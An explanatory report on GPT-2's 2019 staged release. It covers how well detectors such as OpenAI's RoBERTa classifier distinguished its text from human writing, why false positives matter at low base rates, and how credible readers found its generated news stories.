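# GPT-2's staged release: how well its text could be detected and how credible people found it (Solaiman et al., 2019)

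## What OpenAI released in 2019, in what order and why

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. The AI company OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear of misuse, releasing the model in four steps over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reports what OpenAI and its partners learned during that period. Their detector distinguished the full version's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy. Readers gave that version's news stories a mean credibility score of 6.91 on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers saw little evidence that anyone was planning misuse.

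### The model and its four sizes

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly speaking it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them.) Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

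Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write, the program picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2 on this single task. The training data, WebText, was 40 GB of text from slightly over 8 million web pages. To avoid the junk in most web archives, the team collected only pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, where the link had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. OpenAI later used pages from WebText as the sample of human writing in its detection tests.

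The team trained the model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further on their own machines, which is why the argument in 2019 was about publishing them. Larger versions predicted text better. In one test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage that a person could complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. The scores below come from Radford and colleagues.

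| Parameters | Count in the original paper | Layers | Correct on LAMBADA | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 12 | 46.0% | February 2019 |
| 355M | 345M | 24 | 55.5% | May 2019 |
| 774M | 762M | 36 | 60.1% | August 2019 |
| 1.5B | 1,542M | 48 | 63.2% | November 2019 |

The two sets of counts refer to the same models. According to the notes in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository, they differ because of an error in the original figures. On this test, the gains shrink with each increase in model size, and the last increase, from 774M to 1.5B, adds only about three points.

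### Sampling and fine-tuning

The model produces probabilities, and a rule called the sampling method turns them into words. The choice of method affects both how good the text looks and how easily a detector can spot it.

Suppose the text so far is "The ship left the" and the model has only five candidates for the next word. The table gives their probabilities under three rules.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Top-k, with k = 2 | Nucleus, with p = 0.8 |
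|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| port | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| dock | 0.20 | out | 0.24 |
| city | 0.10 | out | out |
| spoon | 0.05 | out | out |

Sampling at temperature 1 draws from the model's full, unmodified distribution, so "spoon" turns up about once in twenty tries. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, it keeps only "harbour" and "port". Nucleus sampling (also known as top-p) adds words, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least p. Here "harbour" and "port" reach only 0.65, so it also keeps "dock", for a total of 0.85.

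The number of words that nucleus sampling keeps therefore changes with the context. After "Thank you very", a model might give "much" a probability of 0.90. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 would then keep only that word, while top-k with k = 2 would also keep the second most likely word. If twenty words each had a probability of 0.05, nucleus sampling would keep sixteen of them and top-k would still keep two.

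The temperature, t, is an adjustable setting. The model first computes a raw score u for each word, and the word's probability is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over all words. A t of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting t to 0.5 in the example would raise "harbour" from 0.40 to 0.58 and cut "spoon" from 0.05 to about 0.01, which makes the text more predictable and repetitive.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed how much these choices affect the output by running the 774M version of GPT-2 under different rules. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes, the output got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they sampled from the full distribution, it drifted into gibberish. They attribute the second failure to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands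 of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up too often. If such tokens make up 5% of the draws, a 200-token passage will contain about ten of them, and each one becomes part of the context for everything that follows. They proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy, and in their tests it gave the best mix of quality and variety.

In April 2019, two months after OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2, "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced nucleus sampling, a method of choosing each token a model generates. The method let the released model produce better text without any change to its weights. A risk assessment made at release can miss later improvements like this.

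Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. It means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specific set of texts, so that it picks up their subject and style. In an early demonstration, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write a review for a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, but it normally requires access to the model's weights.

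### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* (2019), along with a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for sampling from it. It withheld the larger models, the training code and WebText. The post also included samples from the full model, which OpenAI had generated with top-k sampling and picked by hand. OpenAI said that getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and that about half of the outputs on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable.

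In May OpenAI published the 355M model and a large dataset of outputs for people who wanted to study detection or bias without access to the larger models. According to OpenAI's description, the dataset contains 250,000 random samples from each of the four model sizes at temperature 1 and another 250,000 from each with top-k set to 40, or two million in total. It also includes 250,000 WebText documents for comparison. Researchers could study the 1.5B model's output six months before they could download the model.

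In August, OpenAI released the 774M model, the first version of the report and a template for the legal agreement under which it shared models with outside groups. In November, it released the 1.5B model, the detector and a final version of the report with new results.

The May update also introduced the term "staged release", which means publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. In August, Solaiman and colleagues described the whole sequence, including the February release, as a staged release that OpenAI had chosen. But MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI first withheld the model and then revised its stance in May. The February post fits the magazine's account better, because in it OpenAI promised a further public discussion in six months but did not promise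 to release a larger model.

Irene Solaiman, the report's first author, later defined staged release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) as release in stages or gradually over a predetermined amount of time. OpenAI's timetable in 2019 was looser. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the largest model "in a few months" but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774M model, could still change the plan. It did not say how much misuse would change it.

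### What OpenAI feared, and what the pauses were for

OpenAI's February post listed the malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. None of these was new, but OpenAI worried that they would become cheaper, since a program that writes passable text on demand lets a few people do what previously took a staff of writers.

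OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that some researchers could reproduce its results. It argued that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

By May, OpenAI's reasoning had become more specific. It judged the 355M model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and it believed that many groups could already train something similar, so withholding it would have achieved little. OpenAI also weighed factors such as how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help that took, and how strong the demand was for harmless uses. Solaiman and colleagues add that the delays let OpenAI use what it learned from smaller models when deciding about larger ones.

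OpenAI used part of each pause between releases to watch for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sort potential misusers into three tiers: people with few skills and resources, people with moderate programming skills who could build a tool such as a spam bot, and "advanced persistent threats", which are well-funded, often state-backed groups with long-term aims. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding.

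This evidence covers the first two tiers much better than the third. State-backed groups do not plan on public forums, and Solaiman et al. acknowledge that they are harder to monitor. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Outsiders cannot check the monitoring, because OpenAI kept its sources and procedure private so that the people it monitored would not adapt. Solaiman et al. concluded that staged release would mainly affect actors at the low and middle levels.

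By November, OpenAI had less reason to delay releasing the 1.5B model. It noted that others had released larger language models since August, and that readers found the 1.5B model's stories only slightly more credible than the 774M model's. It released the model partly to give other developers a complete staged release to learn from. By then, critics had objected to the delay on several grounds, and other teams had replicated the model.

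### The partners and their agreement

While the larger models were still private, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to them.

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2 online.
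- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", inputs designed to reveal a model's tendency to produce certain kinds of output, for example about race or gender.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another.

The Middlebury group's work shows how fine-tuning could be misused. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie assembled four sets of extremist or ideological writing (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They prompted every copy with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, and joined the results, collecting about 50 such texts per model. Each model's most distinctive words matched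 the ideology of its sources, and a program that sorted the texts by topic clearly grouped them by ideology.

In one lapse, the white supremacist model produced text calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of its source manifestos repeats arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. The experiment shows that someone with the model's weights and a modest number of texts could produce propaganda in a recognizable voice. It did not test whether that propaganda would persuade anyone.

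Partners received either the model itself, under a non-commercial legal agreement, or a secure interface for generating text from it. Under the terms the report summarizes, a partner could use the model only for approved internal research, could not pass it to third parties, and had to update OpenAI on its work every four weeks. The partner also had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited.

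Partners had some protection because OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds, not merely for being unflattering. But OpenAI decided what counted as a safety concern, and the research itself was about safety.

Two of the four partners, Cornell and Middlebury, also supplied co-authors of the report. OpenAI staff and one Harvard researcher wrote the August version, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* noted at the time. The final version has fifteen authors: nine from OpenAI, three from Middlebury, and one each from Harvard, Cornell and Politiwatch. The Politiwatch author, Miles McCain, ran the credibility study with Sarah Kreps of Cornell, and OpenAI generated the stories that readers rated in that study. The report discusses detection research by outside groups, including teams at the University of Washington and Facebook, but most of its evidence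 comes from OpenAI or from people OpenAI had given access. Until November 2019, anyone else who wanted to rerun the tests on the 1.5B model had to use the published samples or train their own copy.

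## The detector: how it reached 95% and where it failed

Between releases, OpenAI tested whether a program could tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It started with very simple methods in May 2019 and finished in November with the detector that reached 95% accuracy. Half of the texts in these tests came from GPT-2 and half from WebText, so random guessing would score 50%.

### Two simple baselines

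The simplest detector only counts words. For each text, it records how often every word and every pair of neighbouring words occurs, and it gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection as a whole (a scheme called TF-IDF). A logistic regression then learns a weight w for each word or pair and turns the weighted counts x into a probability:

P(machine-written) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

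This method ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs, so it cannot detect when a story contradicts itself. It still identified much of GPT-2's text, as these accuracy figures from Solaiman and colleagues show.

| GPT-2 version | Temperature 1 | Top-k, with k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88% | 97% |
| 1.5B | 74% | 93% |

The larger model's text was harder to detect, and the sampling method affected detection even more than model size did. Top-k text is probably easier to detect because it contains fewer unusual words than human writing, a difference a detector can pick up from word counts.

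OpenAI's other baseline was zero-shot detection, which needs no training on examples of machine text. It runs a passage through GPT-2, multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and labels the passage machine-written if the product is above a threshold. The reasoning is that GPT-2 mostly picks words to which it assigns a high probability, while people more often pick less probable ones. Using probabilities from the 1.5B model, this method classified 83% to 85% of top-k texts correctly, a lower accuracy than that of the word-counting baseline.

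It also failed more easily. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model for detection, accuracy dropped to 76%, because fine-tuning had changed the probabilities used to generate the text and the detector still used the old ones.

### Fine-tuning RoBERTa

OpenAI built the November detector from RoBERTa, a language model that processes text but does not generate it. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. OpenAI fine-tuned it on correctly labeled passages from the 1.5B version of GPT-2 and from WebText. The detector gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold above which a passage counts as machine-written. OpenAI made the detector in two sizes, base (125M parameters) and large (355M).

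The researchers then tested the detector on 5,000 new passages from GPT-2 and 5,000 from WebText, each 510 tokens long (roughly 350 words). It was right about 95% of the time on text from the 1.5B model.

The detector reached 95% accuracy under favourable conditions. The human texts used for training and testing came from the same collection, the machine texts came from a known model, and every passage was fairly long. OpenAI also tested the detector with some of these conditions changed.

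### How the sampling method changed the result

Solaiman and colleagues trained the large detector separately on each of 12 sets of GPT-2 text, one for each combination of four model sizes and three sampling methods. For nucleus sampling, they drew p at random between 0.8 and 1. They tested each of the 12 detectors on all 12 kinds of text, which gave 144 accuracy scores. The table below shows some of the scores, all for text from the 1.5B model.

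| Detector trained on | Tested on temperature 1 | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 774M text, temperature 1 | 96.7% | 66.2% | 75.6% |
| 1.5B text, top-k | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| 1.5B text, nucleus | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The middle row has the table's best and worst scores. A detector trained on top-k text was almost perfect on other top-k text but no better than chance on text that the same model generated at temperature 1.

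A score of 99.1% means 90 errors in 10,000 passages, so the detector mislabelled at most 90 of the 5,000 human texts. If the temperature 1 test used the same human texts, at least 4,910 of the detector's 5,020 correct answers there were for human texts. It therefore identified at most 110 of the 5,000 machine texts and labelled nearly everything as human. It had probably learned to recognise machine text by its lack of unlikely words, but text sampled at temperature 1 contains many of them.

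Training on nucleus text avoided this problem, probably because varying p between 0.8 and 1 produces some passages with few unlikely words and others with almost the full range. The detector therefore cannot rely only on how many unlikely words a passage contains. According to *GPT-2 Output Detector*, OpenAI's documentation for the code, OpenAI trained the released versions on a mixture of nucleus and temperature 1 text.

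Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's text often did not work well on text from larger ones. A detector trained on the 124M model's temperature 1 text scored 99.2% on other temperature 1 text from that model and 85.0% on temperature 1 text from the 1.5B model. Scores fell much less between neighbouring sizes. A detector trained on nucleus text from the 774M model, which was public from August, scored 95.7% on the 1.5B model's nucleus text, compared with 96.0% for one trained on the 1.5B model itself.

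The detector was also less accurate on short texts. Its accuracy passed 90% at about 100 tokens, or around 70 English words, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Training it on passages of random length, instead of a fixed length, improved results on short texts considerably.

### Grover and GLTR

Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also worked on detection in 2019. They built Grover, a GPT-2-like model that writes fake news and can also serve as a detector. Solaiman and colleagues report that its largest version detected text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. The Grover team concluded that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, and saw this as a reason to release such models.

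OpenAI's results partly contradict that conclusion. When its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa models of equal size to detect GPT-2's text, RoBERTa was consistently more accurate, although it cannot generate text as GPT-2 does. One advantage is that RoBERTa uses the context on both sides of each word, while GPT-2 uses only what comes before. The contradiction is only partial because the two teams used different generators and different kinds of text. OpenAI did not test whether RoBERTa would beat Grover at detecting Grover's text.

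Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues at Facebook found that their detectors transferred well between generators of similar size and training data, but much less well when the training data differed.

GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann and colleagues, helps people decide for themselves whether a machine wrote a text. It shows the probability a language model assigns to each word, so a reader can see whether almost all the words are predictable. It raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine text from 54% to 72%. That is well below the accuracy of the automatic detectors, though the tests used different texts. Solaiman and colleagues add that it is easier to identify a text as very probably synthetic than to be confident that it is not.

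### Why 95% is not enough

Half of the texts in OpenAI's test set were machine-written, but the share was far smaller in most real collections of text in 2019. Even if a detector kept its 95% accuracy on those collections, most of the texts it flagged as machine-written could have been written by people.

Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector mislabels 5% of machine texts and 5% of human texts. (These error rates are assumed, since OpenAI published only the overall accuracy.) The detector would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 machine-written posts, but it would also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 human ones. Only 16% of its 5,900 flags would be correct.

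In general, if a share s of the texts is machine-written, the detector catches a share t of those, and its false positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are right = s × t / (s × t + (1 − s) × f)

The next table repeats the example with lower error rates.

| Error rate, both ways | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
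| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 99% |

OpenAI similarly wrote in August 2019 that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on a variety of texts (the last two rows). Its methods at the time reached the low to mid-90s. When the RoBERTa detector came out in November, OpenAI said it was not accurate enough to use on its own. It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address.

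The example depends heavily on the share of machine text. If half of the posts were machine-written, a detector with 5% error rates would be right in 95% of its flags. A website that sends flagged posts to a moderator can also tolerate many more false alarms than a school that punishes students for flagged work, because its mistakes do less harm.

Later measurements suggest that the assumed 5% was reasonable. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's detector on about 15,000 human texts, including news, recipes, poems and film reviews. With the threshold at 0.5, the large version wrongly flagged 2.9% of them and the base version 6.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the large version's rate to 0.25%, but a higher threshold makes the detector miss more machine text.

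### The 2019 detector on newer models

RAID is a benchmark for detectors, with more than six million texts from 11 language models. To compare 12 detectors fairly, Dugan and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured how much machine-generated text it caught. These are the results for OpenAI's detector.

| Text from | Large version | Base version |
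|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-3 | 72.4% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 | 33.8% | 42.4% |

The GPT-2 row roughly confirms OpenAI's original result, on other subjects and with human texts from other sources. Below it, accuracy falls with each newer model, though chance level here is 5%, so 33.8% is still better than guessing. The large version was better on GPT-2 and worse on every later model, which suggests that its extra capacity went into learning patterns specific to GPT-2. The sampling method still mattered. On news articles, the base version detected every GPT-2 text generated by always choosing the most likely next word, but only 6.7% of GPT-4 texts sampled at random.

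By 2025 the detector was of little use on new text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the base version on 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They measured how often a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector's results ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the model and type of text, with most near 0.5. Three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, achieved at least 0.96 for every model and type of text.

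Another of their results for the detector is doubtful. They report that it flagged 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5, while RAID reports 6.6% for what appears to be the same model. Reading the detector's scores backwards would produce a gap like this. If they did that, correcting the error would change the range above to 0.22 to 0.60, which is no better.

People can still download the detector, and it may do harm where nobody has tested it. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, a language for which an institution may have no dedicated tool. OpenAI's detector flagged 22.7% of human-written essays as machine-generated.

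The method remains more useful than the 2019 weights. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also fine-tunes RoBERTa, but on text from newer models, and presents the result as a strong baseline. It identifies distribution shift as the remaining problem, meaning that the texts a detector is used on differ from those it was trained on. The top-k detector in OpenAI's grid failed for the same reason.

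### Detectors since 2023

OpenAI released another detector after ChatGPT made machine-written text common. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) says it was trained on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topics, with the machine texts coming from many models. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the detector caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. In the example with 100,000 posts, those rates would give 260 correct flags and 8,910 false ones. OpenAI said the new detector was significantly more reliable than its earlier one on text from recent systems. It withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, less than six months after launch, because of its low accuracy.

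An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, so checking with another of the seven would not have protected those writers.

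The researchers attribute the gap to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n words it is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, as OpenAI's probability threshold did in 2019. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more predictable phrases, so their perplexity is low as well. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose to 56.65%. This supports their explanation, although a flag on an essay that ChatGPT has rewritten is no longer simply a mistake. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, so the result does not automatically apply to later ones.

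Several tests from 2026 found far fewer false alarms. The research group Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 pre-2022 passages by well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. On 297 passages that current models wrote from a plain prompt, the three detectors missed zero, two and one, respectively. Evasion is still possible, and under harder conditions the detectors missed 10% to 18%.

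*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found similar results for college applicants, a more ordinary group of writers. GPTZero and Pangram had very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT's release. The rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as false positives, so treating those labels as proof of AI use will lead to more false accusations.

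General-purpose models have become good detectors too. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were 94% to 95% accurate on prose, with almost no false positives among 9,687 human documents. This roughly matches the 2019 accuracy, but on a harder task that includes text in which a machine wrote up a person's ideas. Without those cases, the models reached 98% to 99%, about the same as the AI-text detector Pangram.

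Small tests cannot confirm the accuracy that OpenAI asked for in 2019. Even with no false alarms in 495 passages, a detector's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a detector that caught every machine-written post in the earlier example would also flag 594 human-written ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

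## How credible readers found the text, and later tests of propaganda

When no one runs a detector, readers have to judge a text for themselves. In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible GPT-2's news stories seemed to readers, using three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. OpenAI's report included some of the results, and Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published the full study as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds, but OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Brundage worked for OpenAI.

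### Hand-picked stories about a ship

The first experiment used a New York Times article about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. Kreps and McCain gave the 355M model the article's first two paragraphs, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. About 500 readers each saw one of these stories or the original article and rated it on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible".

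Kreps and McCain's *Not Your Father's Bots* (Foreign Affairs, reprinted in Majalla) reports that 72% of readers found the best of three GPT-2 stories credible and 58% found the worst credible, compared with 83% for the original. About a quarter of the original's readers said they would share it on social media, and a similar share of readers said the same of the worst GPT-2 story.

The larger models did better. Solaiman and colleagues put the credibility of the 355M stories at about 66% overall. Hand-picked stories from the 774M and 1.5B models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article, and one 774M story scored higher than the original. But these later groups had only about 100 readers each, so a real gap of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

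The researchers selected stories less strictly than their description suggests. According to the study's *Appendix* (2020), they filtered out stories with obvious errors, but two of the errors it gives as examples appear in the stories from the 355M model that it reproduces as the ones readers saw. One story made a congressman the chairman of a committee that does not exist, and another explained "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Most readers still called those stories credible.

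Kreps and McCain were concerned that a propagandist could write a false opening and have GPT-2 write the rest. In their experiment, however, the opening was true and written by professional journalists at the New York Times. It was about 90 words long, nearly a third of the shortest story from the 355M model, so the journalists' writing accounts for part of the ratings. The experiment had no group that read only the opening, which would have shown how much it contributed.

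### Immigration stories and policy views

The second experiment, with 1,506 readers, tested whether GPT-2's stories could change political opinions. The researchers took articles from the Huffington Post (left-leaning), the Associated Press (centre) and Fox News (right-leaning) about a caravan of Central American migrants. The 1.5B model wrote 20 continuations of each article's first sentence, and two people ranked them to choose the best. Readers saw an original article, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning above it, which made nine groups of about 167 people.

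In a summary of the study, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2021) report that Democrats found the Huffington Post article more credible and Republicans the Fox News one, although neither article named its outlet. The warning lowered trust in the Huffington Post version among both Republicans and Democrats. It did not change Democrats' view of the Fox News version, which they had not believed much in the first place. The warning mentioned false information, doctored images and AI-generated content together, so the experiment cannot show which of these lowered readers' trust.

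People's views on immigration did not change, whichever story they read. Support for a border wall also varied with readers' party, not with the story. The researchers concluded that text can sound credible without persuading people, at least on the topics they studied.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 167 people in each group, two groups had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Every group also read about the caravan, so there was no comparison group that had read nothing. And most Americans already had firm opinions on immigration, which one short article was unlikely to change.

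### How the credibility index works

In the first two experiments, a person chose GPT-2's best output. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran a third experiment without this selection. OpenAI used each of three models to generate 300 stories that continued the first sentence of the article about the ship. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences, but discarded no stories. The researchers then drew 200 stories per model at random and recruited about 200 readers for each model, each of whom saw a different story.

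Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the three ratings gives a total between 3 and 12, and subtracting 2 turns it into an index from 1 to 10:

credibility index = believability + accuracy + clarity − 2

The 1.5B model's mean of 6.91 therefore corresponds to a total of 8.91, or 2.97 per question. "Somewhat" was worth 3, so readers on average rated the stories just below "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear.

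This experiment had no human-written story for comparison. A score of 6.91 would be impressive if the original article had scored 7, but much less so if it had scored 9.

In comments that help explain the scores, many readers said they could not follow a logical thread through the story, and one complained that a story from the 355M model described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others cited quotes, details and official statements as reasons to believe a story, though GPT-2 had made them up. Solaiman and colleagues report that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy, and that people often explained errors away. Kreps and McCain likewise write in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers can notice factual or grammatical mistakes and still conclude that a story is authentic.

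The readers were better educated and more likely to be Democrats than Americans in general. Kreps and McCain thought such people might be quicker to spot errors, in which case the general public would have given higher scores. The immigration experiment gives this some support, since college graduates in it were less inclined to believe the stories.

### Two sets of results

OpenAI's report and the journal article give different means for this experiment.

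| GPT-2 version | OpenAI's report (2019) | Journal article (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 6.93 |

The means for the two larger models are nearly the same in both publications, but the 355M model's mean is more than half a point higher in the journal article. As a result, the three means are statistically indistinguishable in the article, whereas the 355M model's stories were significantly less credible than the others in the report. The appendix's figures imply that scores had a standard deviation of about 2, so with 200 readers per model, two means had to differ by about 0.4 for the difference to be significant.

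The *Appendix* does not explain the change, and one of its tests makes the change more puzzling. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of scores by calculating the share of readers at or below each score, then finding the largest difference between the two shares. The *Appendix* gives a largest difference of 0.61 between the 355M and 774M models, which means that at some score, this share was 61 percentage points higher for the 355M model.

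The journal's means are too close together to allow a gap that large. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the difference between two means equals the sum of the gaps at the nine scores from 1 to 9. One of these gaps is 0.61, and according to the same test none of the others is lower than −0.055. The means must therefore differ by at least

0.61 − 8 × 0.055 = 0.17

but the journal's differ by only 0.07. The report's difference of 0.65 is possible, though only if the other eight gaps nearly cancel out, which would be unusual. If the researchers ran the test on the credibility index, at least one of their calculations probably mishandled the 355M scores. They deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others can recalculate the means.

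In November 2019 OpenAI wrote that the small increase in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model. The correction does not weaken that argument, because the increase is small in both versions. But if the journal's means are right, credibility hardly depended on model size, and the experiment gave no more reason to withhold the 774M model than the 355M model. In that case, the index may also be too coarse to detect improvements that matter in other ways.

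### Telling human and machine text apart

None of the three surveys asked readers whether a person or a machine had written the story. Kreps and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the abstract of their journal article that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" the two. In the abstract of their working paper, they called the ship experiment a test of "human detection". They changed this to "human perceptions" in the journal version but kept the conclusion.

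The closest evidence comes from the October 2019 comments, in which several readers suspected fake news but none suggested that a machine had written the story. However, they were asked why they found the story credible or not, and in 2019 few people would have thought of a machine unprompted.

Solaiman and colleagues summarize a study by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance at telling GPT-2's text from human writing. University students who had first worked through several examples as a group did much better. Text from top-k sampling was the hardest for people to identify, although it was the easiest for most automatic detectors. Top-k sampling leaves out unlikely words, which makes the text sound less odd to a reader but also helps a program spot it.

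Larger models soon made machine text harder to tell from human text. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested untrained people on stories, news articles and recipes. Participants were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from its successor, GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Short training raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%.

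One reason people do so badly is that they rely on misleading cues, according to *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023). In its experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether job, dating and home-rental profiles were written by a person or a machine, with 50% to 52% accuracy. They took cues such as first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but language models use all of these too. By selecting text with the right cues, the researchers could make machine-written profiles seem more human than those written by people.

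Experience with language models helps people detect machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer gave 300 articles to five people who often used language models for writing. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one article, even though some of the machine-written ones had been paraphrased to disguise them. People who rarely used language models performed close to chance. Readers in 2019 had almost no chance to gain that experience, so their results provide little evidence of how well people can learn to spot machine text.

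### Extremist text and the Grover test

The Middlebury researchers judged the output of their four extremist models by its vocabulary and topics. A text can do well on both measures and still be incoherent or unconvincing.

The Middlebury group's account, which the report reprints, describes no test with readers and lists a survey of experts and non-experts as future work. Solaiman and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that the group confirmed that fine-tuning on narrow datasets tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human.

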